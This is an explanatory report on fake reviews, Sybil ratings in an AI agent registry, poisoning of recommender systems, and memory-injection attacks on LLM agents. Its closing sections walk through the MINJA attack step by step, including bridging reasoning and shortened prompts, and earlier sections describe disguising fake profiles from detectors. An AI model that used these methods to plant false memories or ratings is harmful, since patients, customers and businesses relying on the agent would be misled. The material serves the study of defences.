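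The evidence on five-star reviews cannot rule out that TripAdvisor's users simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The estimated effects of ownership and independence fell by about half once the researchers controlled for features such as a hotel's age and class. The evidence on bad reviews is stronger. Taste could explain it only if travellers disliked a hotel because of who owned the hotel next door, which they can rarely find out, and if this dislike were stronger on TripAdvisor. The effects were also absent where nobody had a motive to fake reviews. A hotel's own ownership did not predict its bad reviews, and its neighbours' ownership did not predict its five-star reviews.

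The method measures only the difference between hotels with stronger and weaker motives to fake reviews. If every hotel in the sample had ten fake reviews, the comparison would show no difference. The six and seven extra reviews therefore don't estimate the total number of fake reviews on TripAdvisor.

Mayzlin and colleagues also examined accounts that had posted only once, which wrote 23 per cent of the TripAdvisor reviews. These reviews were more extreme than average but less closely linked to a motive for faking them. TripAdvisor may have deleted the crudest fakes, or careful cheats may have avoided such conspicuous accounts.

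### Filtered restaurants and reviews for sale

Yelp runs software that filters out reviews it considers suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the filtered reviews as a stand-in for fakes. The filter had removed about 16 per cent of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to have them. When a restaurant faced more competition, it received more suspicious negative reviews.

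A filter can create patterns that have nothing to do with cheating. If it distrusts new accounts, it may remove honest reviews of a new restaurant whose first customers have just joined the site. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation, and the main findings held. This check supports the conclusions about who cheats, but the 16 per cent is still the share of reviews that Yelp's software removed, which includes any honest reviews removed by mistake and excludes any fakes that the software missed.

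The most direct evidence comes from observing sellers as they buy reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and noted which products were involved and for how long. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon’s Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?*, there were more than 20 such groups, with an average of 16,000 members and more than 500 posts a day. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

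Ratings and review counts rose while sellers were buying fake reviews, but the gains faded within one or two months. In an article on the website of the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that eight weeks after the buying stopped, average ratings had fallen by 6.3 per cent and sales ranks by 21.5 per cent. One-star ratings from disappointed customers had become common. The timing suggests that many of the products were poor and that the fake reviews had misled people into buying them. He and colleagues also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy towards fake reviews to separate the effect of ratings from that of advertising or price cuts, and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

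The reviewers in these groups bought the products and the sellers compensated them afterwards, so their reviews would have passed a proof-of-purchase check. The purchase requirement on Expedia probably worked better because a hotel owner would have had to arrange and pay for a separate booking for every fake, while an Amazon seller could recruit thousands of willing strangers in one place. The study covers only sellers who recruited in the groups the assistants had joined, so it does not measure how common fake reviews are on Amazon as a whole.

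Amazon ratings recovered because deceived buyers had the product and could complain about it. False memory entries are seldom corrected this way.

All of these reviews date from before chatbots could write a convincing one in seconds, which matters most for detectors that judge wording. Mayzlin and colleagues criticised an earlier detector for relying on wording. Its developers had hired people to write fake reviews of hotels they had never visited, and found that the fakes contained less detail about room layout. But a hotel employee knows the layout, and a language model can be given a floor plan. The comparison of TripAdvisor with Expedia doesn't depend on wording, so it would work just as well on machine-written reviews.

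### The effect of one false vote

A fake rating can also change how honest people rate. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a social news site whose users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single false vote and left the others alone. The next reader of a comment with a false up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers voted to cancel them.

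Because comments received false votes at random, differences in quality cannot explain the result, though they might in the hotel and restaurant data. But votes on comments are free and concern opinions, so the effect may differ in size for reviews of products people have paid for.

The result means that a site cannot fully undo a false vote by deleting it, because the honest votes it attracted remain. Likewise, entries that have propagated from a poisoned one stay in an agent's memory after someone deletes the original.

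### A public registry of AI agents

An AI agent that hires another agent needs some way to judge an agent it doesn't know. ERC-8004, a technical standard introduced on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, provides public records for this purpose. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, to which anyone can add entries for a small fee. Under the standard, one registry lists agents and another stores ratings of them. A third, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet operating during the period studied.

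Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

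The registry publishes no official score. Software that consults it chooses which reviewers and categories to include and gets back a plain average. The standard warns that including every reviewer invites Sybil attacks, and it relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

The ratings also don't share a scale. Some run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. Some are true-or-false values, and hundreds on Base are revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label, "review", mix two scales, so a 4 may be excellent or terrible.

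The permitted values are also practically unlimited, which lets a single rating outweigh all the others. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one more rating of

$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Cairn's scale of 0 to 1 rules this out.

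With a cap of $v_{\max}$ on each rating, an attacker who wants to raise the average to $\tau$ needs

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{v_{\max}-\tau} \right\rceil$$

ratings at the maximum. For the categories that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needs just one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Few agents have enough ratings to resist, since the average rated agent has two on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BSC.

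Very few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. The standard lets a reviewer attach proof of payment or a link to the task performed, but at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain have neither. Because reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, the researchers also searched Base for the type of payment that agents there commonly use. They found that 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made such a payment to anyone. Some of these reviewers may have used free services or paid in another way, but few reviewers can be shown to have been customers.

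### Following the money between reviewers

The registry's only rule against manipulation bars an agent's owner or operator from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening another account, but the new account needs currency to pay the fees, and somebody has to send it. Because transfers on a blockchain are public, Xiong and colleagues could trace who first funded each reviewer's account, who first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if their funding led back to a common source, even if it had moved between blockchains.

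| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The last two rows matter most to anyone relying on the scores. On Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves nearly nine in ten rated agents with no score. At median fees, posting all the flagged ratings on the three blockchains would have cost only about $500.

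Some of the groups clearly acted together. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. The accounts gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of their ratings. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these accounts then became inactive.

The choice of agents to rate is suspicious too. About 41 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no description file, so customers could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to reach them. Few of their ratings seem likely to reflect experience of using them.

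Accounts can coordinate their ratings without lying. A company that tests agents automatically from 20 accounts would leave much the same trail as the group on BSC. Among BSC agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points. On Ethereum they raised it by 11, which looks more like ballot stuffing.

The funding rule can also flag unrelated people. Many people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new account, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from the same address. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as a source of shared funding, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchanges and give no error rate. A company that provides accounts for its users could create the same false link.

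Only 770 ratings on Base came with proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them, or 92.6 per cent, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the proofs are worthless, since nobody checks them. But they also traced the payment codes in 669 of these ratings to real transfers, nearly all into the escrow account of one agent marketplace. The rule left only 57 of the 770 unflagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings must cite a real payment. The reviewers may have been fakes who paid or copied someone else's payment code, but they may also have been genuine customers whose accounts the marketplace had funded.

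The rule also misses manipulation by attackers who fund each account from an unrelated source. It fails to link the 80 short-lived accounts on Base by their funding, because their money came through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found that group only by looking up who had operated the contract. The percentages in the table could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows by how much.

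Another test does not depend on the funding rule. If ratings measured quality, an agent listed on two blockchains should score about equally well on both. For 159 agents with ratings on BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, or practically zero. Differences in scale could account for part of this, but knowing that would not help a buyer looking at the scores.

### Motive and price

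In the hotel and restaurant studies, owners manipulated reviews more if they had a close competitor or a weak reputation, and less if they had a chain's name to protect. Motive predicted very little on Base, where 94 per cent of the rated agents with a declared service had received flagged ratings, as had 98.5 per cent of those without even a description file. Agents on Base that had received identifiable payments had earned a median of only 70 cents, so increased sales are unlikely to explain most of the activity.

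Ethereum, where a rating costs about 20 times as much, looks more like the hotel market. Flagged ratings reached 81 per cent of rated agents with a service but only 9 per cent of those without a description file. Three blockchains are too few to show that the fee caused the difference, and they differ in many other ways. But it is a plausible cause, since a higher fee gives a cheat reason to choose targets worth the money, while at a quarter of a cent it is easier to rate everything.

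A company can use motive to predict who might poison a shared memory only if writing to it takes effort or money. At the coffee company introduced earlier, the obvious suspects are competing suppliers, who have the same commercial motive as the companies that plant preferences for themselves in AI assistants' memories. But if anyone with an email address can write to the memory, the coffee company will also have to deal with people who have no particular reason to target it.

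The risk of punishment also deters people from posting fake reviews and ratings, but it does little when a new identity costs less than a cent. The Irish hotel group risked harm to its reputation and its other hotels, while the 79 silent accounts on Base had served their purpose before anyone examined them.

### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard. Search tools would hide agents that fail a basic check that they are in service, and every category of rating would have a declared unit and range. The registry would replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean and limit how much one reviewer can contribute (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). Each rating would have to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least show whether it does. Reviewers would put down a deposit they could lose in a dispute, or their influence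 would depend on how much they had paid. The registry would also group accounts by funding source or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and stop every account in an owner's group from rating that owner's agent.

They have not built or tested these changes, but their figures can be used to estimate roughly what each could do. Limiting the range of ratings would block the single rating of −155,000. An attacker would then need 171 zeros to pull the most-rated agent's average below 90, which would still cost less than $10 on Ethereum and about 50 cents on Base. A median is much harder to move, because the attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. This agent would require around 1,550, but they would cost only about $4 at Base's fees. For an agent with two honest ratings, three false ones would be enough.

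Limiting each reviewer's contribution would force an attacker to open more accounts, and counting accounts with the same funding source as one reviewer would make that harder. Once this rule is public, though, attackers will fund their accounts separately, while honest customers of the same exchange will still share a source and therefore one capped vote. Attested identities would avoid that problem, but they require a central authority to attest them. Such an authority is necessary under Douceur's theorem, but an open registry is meant to do without one.

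Requiring a verified payment would probably have the largest effect, since few current ratings have one. The check would have to confirm that the reviewer's own account paid the agent a meaningful amount before rating it. Attackers could still pay their own agents and get most of the money back. Requiring deposits would make this more expensive, but it would also keep out reviewers with little money, and someone would have to settle disputes.

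Checking invoices would work better for the coffee company, because the company is a party to every sale and a competitor that buys from it doesn't get the money back. But an invoice proves only that a customer bought something. A competitor could order one bag of beans and then report, as a paying customer, that the grinders keep breaking down.

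## Experiments with fake profiles in recommender systems

Researchers who study live rating sites have to infer which reviews are fake. In an experiment, they can add fake reviews to a copy of real data, so they know exactly how many there are and can measure their effect. Most of these experiments concern recommender systems. Many recommenders resemble an agent's memory more closely than a site-wide average does, because they pick out the few people or items that seem most relevant to a user and ignore the rest.

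### How invented readers change a recommendation

Collaborative filtering recommends to each person what similar people liked. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues illustrate it with readers who rate books from 0 to 1. An attacker, Eve, wants the system to recommend her book to Alice. Here is part of their example, with names added for the other readers.

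| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Eve's book | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Dev | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

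The correlation is 1 if two people's ratings rise and fall exactly together and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Suppose the system takes the three readers most similar to Alice and averages their ratings of Eve's book, with more weight for closer matches. Without the fakes, it consults Carla, Dev and Ben:

$$\frac{0.97\times 0+0.87\times 0.2+0.33\times 0.2}{0.97+0.87+0.33}\approx 0.11.$$

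Once Eve has added her fakes, the three closest readers are Fake 1, Fake 2 and Carla:

$$\frac{1.00\times 1+0.97\times 1+0.97\times 0}{1.00+0.97+0.97}\approx 0.67.$$

All seven genuine readers in the full example rated the book 0.2 or lower, but six of them no longer affect the prediction.

This method is user-based because it compares the table's rows. An item-based recommender compares columns and suggests books whose ratings resemble those of books Alice enjoys. Eve's fakes would fail against it because, although she can write a whole row herself, she can add only a few cells to each column, and those don't make her book's ratings resemble those of Alice's favourites.

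### Families of fake profile

Eve copied Alice's ratings exactly, which few real attackers could do. The standard attacks need less information. Each fake user gives the target item the highest rating, and the attacks differ in how the fake users rate the other items.

| Family | Ratings of other items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, around the average of all ratings | One overall average |
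| Average | Random, around each item's own average | Every item's average, which many sites display |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few very popular items, random for the others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for one audience's favourites, lowest marks for the others | What that audience likes |
| Optimised | Whatever a calculation finds most effective | The algorithm, and often its settings and data |

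*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) reports that average profiles can work while rating only a few other items, whereas random profiles usually have to rate nearly the whole catalogue. Bandwagon profiles do almost as well as average ones without needing to know each item's average rating, because they rate a few popular items that a large share of genuine users have also rated.

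### Early tests on film ratings

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) ran an early test of this kind with data from MovieLens, a film site that their research group operates. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased titles to old favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They then counted how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40, because half of the searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 titles.

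| 100 fake users | Change in predicted rating (1–5 scale) | Target films in the average top 40, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| User-based, random profiles | +0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
| User-based, average profiles | +1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based, random profiles | +0.07 | 0.24 → 0.79 |
| Item-based, average profiles | +0.47 | 0.24 → 0.52 |

On the user-based system, the promoted films took up more than a quarter of the average list. The item-based system was much less affected. Random profiles barely changed its predictions but more than tripled the films' presence in the top 40, which shows why rank matters more than predicted ratings.

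An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed these attacks, because the average error of the system's predictions rose by at most 0.023 of a point. Obscure films were the easiest to push on the user-based system. For half of the 22 target films, 100 fake profiles outnumbered the real users who had rated the film.

The fakes made up only 1.3 per cent of users but supplied about a quarter of all ratings in the poisoned data, because each one rated every film. They did this because both recommenders discount the similarity of people who have few films in common. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could catch the fakes simply by looking for accounts with an unreasonable number of ratings. They undertook the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were rigging the ratings of new films. They looked hard for signs of this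 on the live site and found none.

Williams and colleagues then designed the segment attack to work against item-based systems. They used a smaller MovieLens dataset of 943 users and added about ten fake profiles that gave top ratings to the target and to well-known horror films such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The average effect across all users was unremarkable, but the item-based system's prediction for the target rose by about 0.6 of a point among people who liked at least three of the five chosen horror films. A test that reports only the average would hide this effect on the customers a horror film's seller most wants to reach.

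In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues ran more extensive simulations and concluded that user-based and item-based systems are each highly vulnerable to at least one type of attack. Hybrid systems, which also use information other than ratings, may be more robust. Burke and colleagues give the example of Google's search engine, which doesn't rank a page with misleading keywords highly unless other pages also link to it.

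### Profiles tuned by optimisation

Later researchers used algorithms to compute the fake ratings. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) attacked matrix factorisation, a method that learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. Their attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the genuine ratings. The attacker starts with arbitrary fake ratings, calculates how a small change in each would alter the predictions after the system retrains, adjusts the ratings in the direction that most furthers the attacker's goal, and repeats.

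On MovieLens data with 138,000 users, the tuned profiles were better than random ones at both reducing the accuracy of predictions overall and raising the predicted rating of a chosen film. Li and colleagues did not measure whether that film rose in anyone's recommendations, and Lam and Riedl's results show that effects on predicted ratings and on recommendations can differ. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) later presented an attack on the recommendation lists, which first identifies the genuine users with the most influence over whether a target item is recommended.

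*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) measured how fake users change the lists of recommended items. A graph-based recommender links each user to the items they have rated. To recommend films to Alice, it takes a random walk along these links, from Alice to a film she rated, then to another person who rated it, and so on. At each step the walk has a fixed chance of jumping back to Alice. The system recommends the unrated films that the walk visits most often. A fake user who has rated both one of Alice's films and the film the attacker wants to promote creates a path between them, so the attacker has to choose the films that create the most useful paths.

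To solve it, Fang and colleagues minimise a sum over the items $i$ in each user's current list $L_u$:

$$l_u=\sum_{i\in L_u}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{ui}-p_{ut})/b}},$$

where $p_{ui}$ is the walk's share of visits to item $i$, $p_{ut}$ its share of visits to the target, and $b$ a small constant. A term is close to 1 when item $i$ is well ahead of the target and close to 0 when it is well behind, so the sum roughly counts the items that the target still has to overtake. Each fake rates ten items besides the target, with ratings that are typical for those items.

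The attack was tested on the 943 MovieLens users and on 5,073 Amazon video customers. Each target in this table had at most five genuine ratings, and each figure is the share of genuine users who saw the target in their top ten recommendations.

| Fake users, as a share of genuine ones | MovieLens, random profiles | MovieLens, optimised | Amazon video, random profiles | Amazon video, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
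| None | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.42% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0% | 1.3% | 25.0% | 28.5% |

Fang and colleagues describe the rise from 0.01 to 5.8 per cent as a roughly 580-fold improvement. The ratio is large because almost nobody saw the item before the attack, and more than nine in ten users still didn't see it afterwards. The difference in results between the datasets is more informative. The average Amazon video had 4.5 ratings, so 51 fake profiles could make an obscure one look popular, while the average MovieLens film had about 60 ratings and the attacker had only nine fake profiles.

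Optimisation helped most when there were few fake profiles. With 5 per cent fakes in the Amazon data, random profiles did nearly as well. The advantage also almost disappeared when Fang and colleagues used the same profiles against a matrix-factorisation system that the attacker knew nothing about. With 1 per cent fakes and randomly chosen Amazon targets, 41.6 per cent of users saw the target after the optimised attack and 41.4 per cent after the random one. An attacker who doesn't know the system may therefore gain little from sophisticated methods, but may not need them if the data is sparse.

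### Detecting fakes, and hiding them again

Random and average profiles lack the patterns found in genuine tastes, where someone who loves one horror film will probably like others. *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) used this difference to find fakes without any labelled examples. The method applies principal component analysis, which summarises a large table by the few patterns that explain most of its variation. Crude fakes contribute very little to these patterns, so the method ranks users by contribution and removes those at the bottom, though the operator has to decide how many. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) had already reported high accuracy for two detectors of this kind.

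One attacker's fake profiles are often generated in the same way, so they can also be sought as a group. *Shilling Attack Detection* proposes looking for clusters of profiles with telltale ratings of the other items, rather than judging each profile by its rating of the target.

Li and colleagues showed how an attacker could adapt. Their most damaging profiles rated films chosen uniformly at random, and a standard statistical test told them apart from genuine users. They then drew new fakes with a probability that balances disguise against damage:

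$$P(F)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\frac{(F_{ij}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta R(F)\Big).$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is fake user $i$'s rating of film $j$, $\xi_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and spread of genuine ratings of that film, and $R(F)$ is the attacker's gain. The first term penalises unusual ratings, and $\beta$ sets how much disguise the attacker gives up to increase $R(F)$. With $\beta=0.6$, the fake users passed the test and did only slightly less damage.

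Passing one test that the attacker knows about is only a limited success, though. The formula makes each rating plausible by itself but does not reproduce the correlations among a real person's ratings, so a principal-component detector might still catch the fakes. Li and colleagues suggest checking these correlations as a defence. The attacker could respond by copying real customers' profiles, as Eve did, but a search for near-duplicates might then find the copies.

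Williams and colleagues hoped that detection would leave attackers with no good option, because more realistic profiles have less effect, and using more of them to compensate makes an attack easier to detect. Fang and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether larger attacks are easier to detect. They trained a detector on 150 genuine users and 150 fakes made with the same attack, which is more help than an operator would normally have. On the Amazon data, it missed 22 per cent of the optimised fakes when there was one for every 100 genuine users, and 50 per cent when there were five. They suggest this is because larger groups of fakes have more varied patterns. Another likely reason is that the detector looks for ratings far from an item's average, and enough fakes will move the target item's average towards their own rating.

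Removing the suspected fakes still helped. In the 1 per cent attack, the share of users who saw a randomly chosen target fell from 6.3 to 2.0 per cent, and in the 5 per cent attack from 30 to 18 per cent. But the detector also flagged about 7 per cent of genuine customers, so in the smaller attack the operator would have excluded about 370 real people to catch 40 fakes.

### Stored ratings and live users

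All of these experiments replay stored ratings, so nobody sees a manipulated recommendation and reacts to it. On a live site, users' reactions could strengthen or weaken an attack. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which users shifted their ratings towards the prediction the system displayed, even when it was wrong. That would strengthen an attack, much as a false up-vote attracts honest ones. Disappointed customers would weaken it, as they did on Amazon. The experiments measure how much a given set of fake profiles can change a given algorithm's output, which is only the first step towards harming anyone.

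### Language models on both sides

Recent work has made fake profiles more complete. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews to the ratings. In earlier attempts, poor text made the fakes less effective and easier to notice. Its method uses one component to generate the profiles and two others to refine them, so that they work on unfamiliar recommenders and attract little attention. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) covers recommenders that also use personal attributes, and its method invents attributes to match each fake's ratings. Site operators can no longer assume that a detailed customer profile with fluent reviews took a person any effort.

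Attackers may also need fewer fake profiles. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes a target item through a "trigger" item that links it to the intended users. For example, the seller of an unknown coffee grinder might link it to a cleaning product that café owners already buy. In tests on four datasets and three recommender models, this increased the target's exposure with fake profiles numbering as little as 0.05 per cent of users, or five in a system with 10,000 users.

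In *The Like Trap* (2026), the victim is a language model agent with a human user's profile that browses a social media feed and reacts to posts. The recommender favours posts that resemble the profile and also takes account of the agent's likes. The attacker knows the user's biography and publishes one batch of posts written to match it. If the agent likes one, the recommender shows it more of the batch, and each further like strengthens the effect. The attacker aims to fill much of the feed, eventually even with posts that have little to do with the user. Knowing which embedding model the recommender uses helps the attacker, but the attack remains feasible without this knowledge.

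In this experiment, a similarity score chooses the posts and the agent reads them. A recommender that used a language model to choose items would give attackers another route, because the model can read product descriptions as well as ratings. Burke and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that systems that rely on descriptions can be attacked with misleading keywords, as search engines can. Sellers write the descriptions, so this route requires no fake customers.

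### Resemblance and coordination in memory

A memory entry has to resemble a later request, just as Eve's fake profiles had to resemble Alice's. An attacker who wants to mislead the coffee company's salesperson about a café's deliveries does not need to know the salesperson, only roughly how someone would ask the assistant to book a delivery. Guessing that wording is easier than imitating a customer's taste across dozens of products.

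Lam and Riedl's work also suggests that retrieving more entries may not protect an agent. A reviewer of their paper suspected that the user-based system was vulnerable because it consulted only 20 similar users. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500, and the system became slightly easier to manipulate. Only people who have rated a film can inform a prediction about it, so for an obscure film the system runs out of honest raters before it runs out of fake ones. A company's memory holds few notes on most subjects, so it would run out of honest notes just as quickly.

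Attackers can also coordinate entries in an agent's memory, as they do with fake profiles. One planted note might report that a supplier has discontinued its grinder, and another might name a rival's model as the approved replacement. Each is an ordinary business note, but together they steer a sale. A filter that checks entries one at a time would have no basis for blocking either, so a defender would have to compare entries and writers with one another, as the clustering methods do with profiles. The defender would have less to compare, however, because someone poisoning a memory might leave only one note per account. Fang and colleagues' fake profiles each left eleven ratings, and half of the profiles still escaped detection in the largest attack.

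## Experiments on memory that several users share

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an ordinary user can poison a memory store that all users share. Their attack, MINJA, succeeds only if the agent itself writes a false record and later retrieves it when another user asks about the same subject.

### How an agent comes to write a false record

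MINJA works on agents that learn from their own past cases. When a request $q$ arrives, the agent finds the $k$ most similar past requests and puts them in its context, each with the reasoning that followed it:

$$(q_1,R_{q_1}),\ (q_2,R_{q_2}),\ \ldots,\ (q_k,R_{q_k}),\ q.$$

The model tends to follow the reasoning in these examples when it reasons about $q$. Anyone who can supply a few of the examples can therefore steer the answer without messaging the agent during the victim's session.

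The attacker chooses a victim term $v$ and a target term $t$, such as the numbers of two hospital patients. The aim is that a doctor who asks about patient $v$ gets the data of patient $t$. The ideal record for this purpose is

$$\big(a_v,\ [\,b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}]\big).$$

Here $a_v$ is an ordinary question about $v$, and $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that would correctly answer the same question about $t$. The "bridging steps" $b_{v,t}$ come between them and might include, for instance, a remark that the first patient's data is now filed under the second. Without them, the jump from one patient to another would make no sense, and the model would be unlikely to copy it.

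An ordinary question would not lead an agent to write such a bridge, so the attacker adds a few sentences to the question that assert the false link and argue from it. The agent repeats the link at the start of its reasoning, looks up the wrong patient and saves the exchange. This first record is of limited use to the attacker because its question includes sentences no doctor would write, so a search based on a doctor's question may miss it.

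The attacker then asks the question again without the last part of the added text. The search returns the earlier record as an example, and the model follows it and writes the bridge, although the question now includes less of the text that prompts it. Dong and colleagues shorten the text four or five times, until only the plain question is left. The final record pairs a question anyone might ask with reasoning that contains the false link. They repeat the process with different questions about the same term, so that most questions a later user might ask about it are close to a malicious example.

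A competitor could try this on the coffee company's assistant. The competitor would ask for the price of a popular grinder and claim that another model has replaced it, then repeat the request with shorter and shorter versions of the claim until the assistant makes the substitution unprompted. A salesperson who later asked for a quote on the popular grinder would get one for the other model, with an explanation that looks like the company's own knowledge.

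### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents. RAP, a shopping agent, worked in a shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. EHRAgent, a medical agent, wrote code to query two hospital databases of real patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The third agent, which they built themselves, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

The researchers ran nine experiments for each combination of agent, data and model, each with a different pair of terms. In most experiments, the attacker had 15 attack queries, shuffled among 50 honest queries from other users. The researchers then asked the agent 30 new questions containing the victim term. For the question-answering agent, they used 10 attack queries, 30 honest queries and 10 new questions.

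| Agent, data and model | What the attacker wanted | Write success | Behavioural success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | Another patient's data | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical, eICU, GPT-4 | Another medicine | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4 | Another product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Another product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |
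| Question answering, GPT-4o | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2 per cent for write success and 76.8 per cent for behavioural success. Write success here is the share of attack queries that led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning. Behavioural success is the share of later questions about the victim term that did so, not a share of all sessions. In a hospital with thousands of patients, staff would see the wrong data only when they asked about the one patient the attacker had picked.

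Results also varied widely between pairs, from 43 to 77 per cent on MIMIC-III and from 30 to 100 per cent for the question-answering agent with GPT-4o. That agent was tested on ten questions per pair, so a single answer shifts a pair's rate by ten points.

The attack did little harm on questions that did not mention the victim term, except on MMLU, where the agent's accuracy on them fell by ten points. The MMLU agent retrieves five records at a time, and for these questions an average of only 3.2 were honest. An attacker whose records are often retrieved for unrelated questions is more likely to be discovered.

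GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The weakness itself is more likely to persist, because an agent keeps past cases in order to imitate them, and a model that ignored them would gain nothing from its memory. A more capable model could still avoid the mistake by checking the supposed link between two patients against the database before relying on it.

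### Competition from honest records

The shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memories, and the medical agent started with four records. The attacker then supplied at least 15 of the next 65 queries, or 23 per cent. More importantly, the researchers chose honest queries that were unrelated to the victim term, so when a doctor asked about the victim, every stored record about that patient came from the attacker. A fake reviewer has the same advantage when no one else has reviewed a product.

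Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest queries while keeping the attack the same size. These are the rates of behavioural success, averaged over three pairs:

| Honest queries | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Medical, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Having more honest records in memory weakened the attack only on MIMIC-III. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because questions in that dataset are short and differ little between patients, so a record about another patient can match a question more closely than the attacker's record does. The name of a medicine or product probably distinguishes a question more clearly, so records about other medicines or products would not match it better than the attacker's, however many there are.

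The attack worked about equally well with six different embedding models, and adding random noise to the embeddings lowered behavioural success on the shopping agent only from 97.8 to 95.6 per cent. Behavioural success fell more when someone else had already poisoned the medical agent's memory for a different pair, from 50 to 30 per cent on MIMIC-III and from 87 to 70 per cent on eICU.

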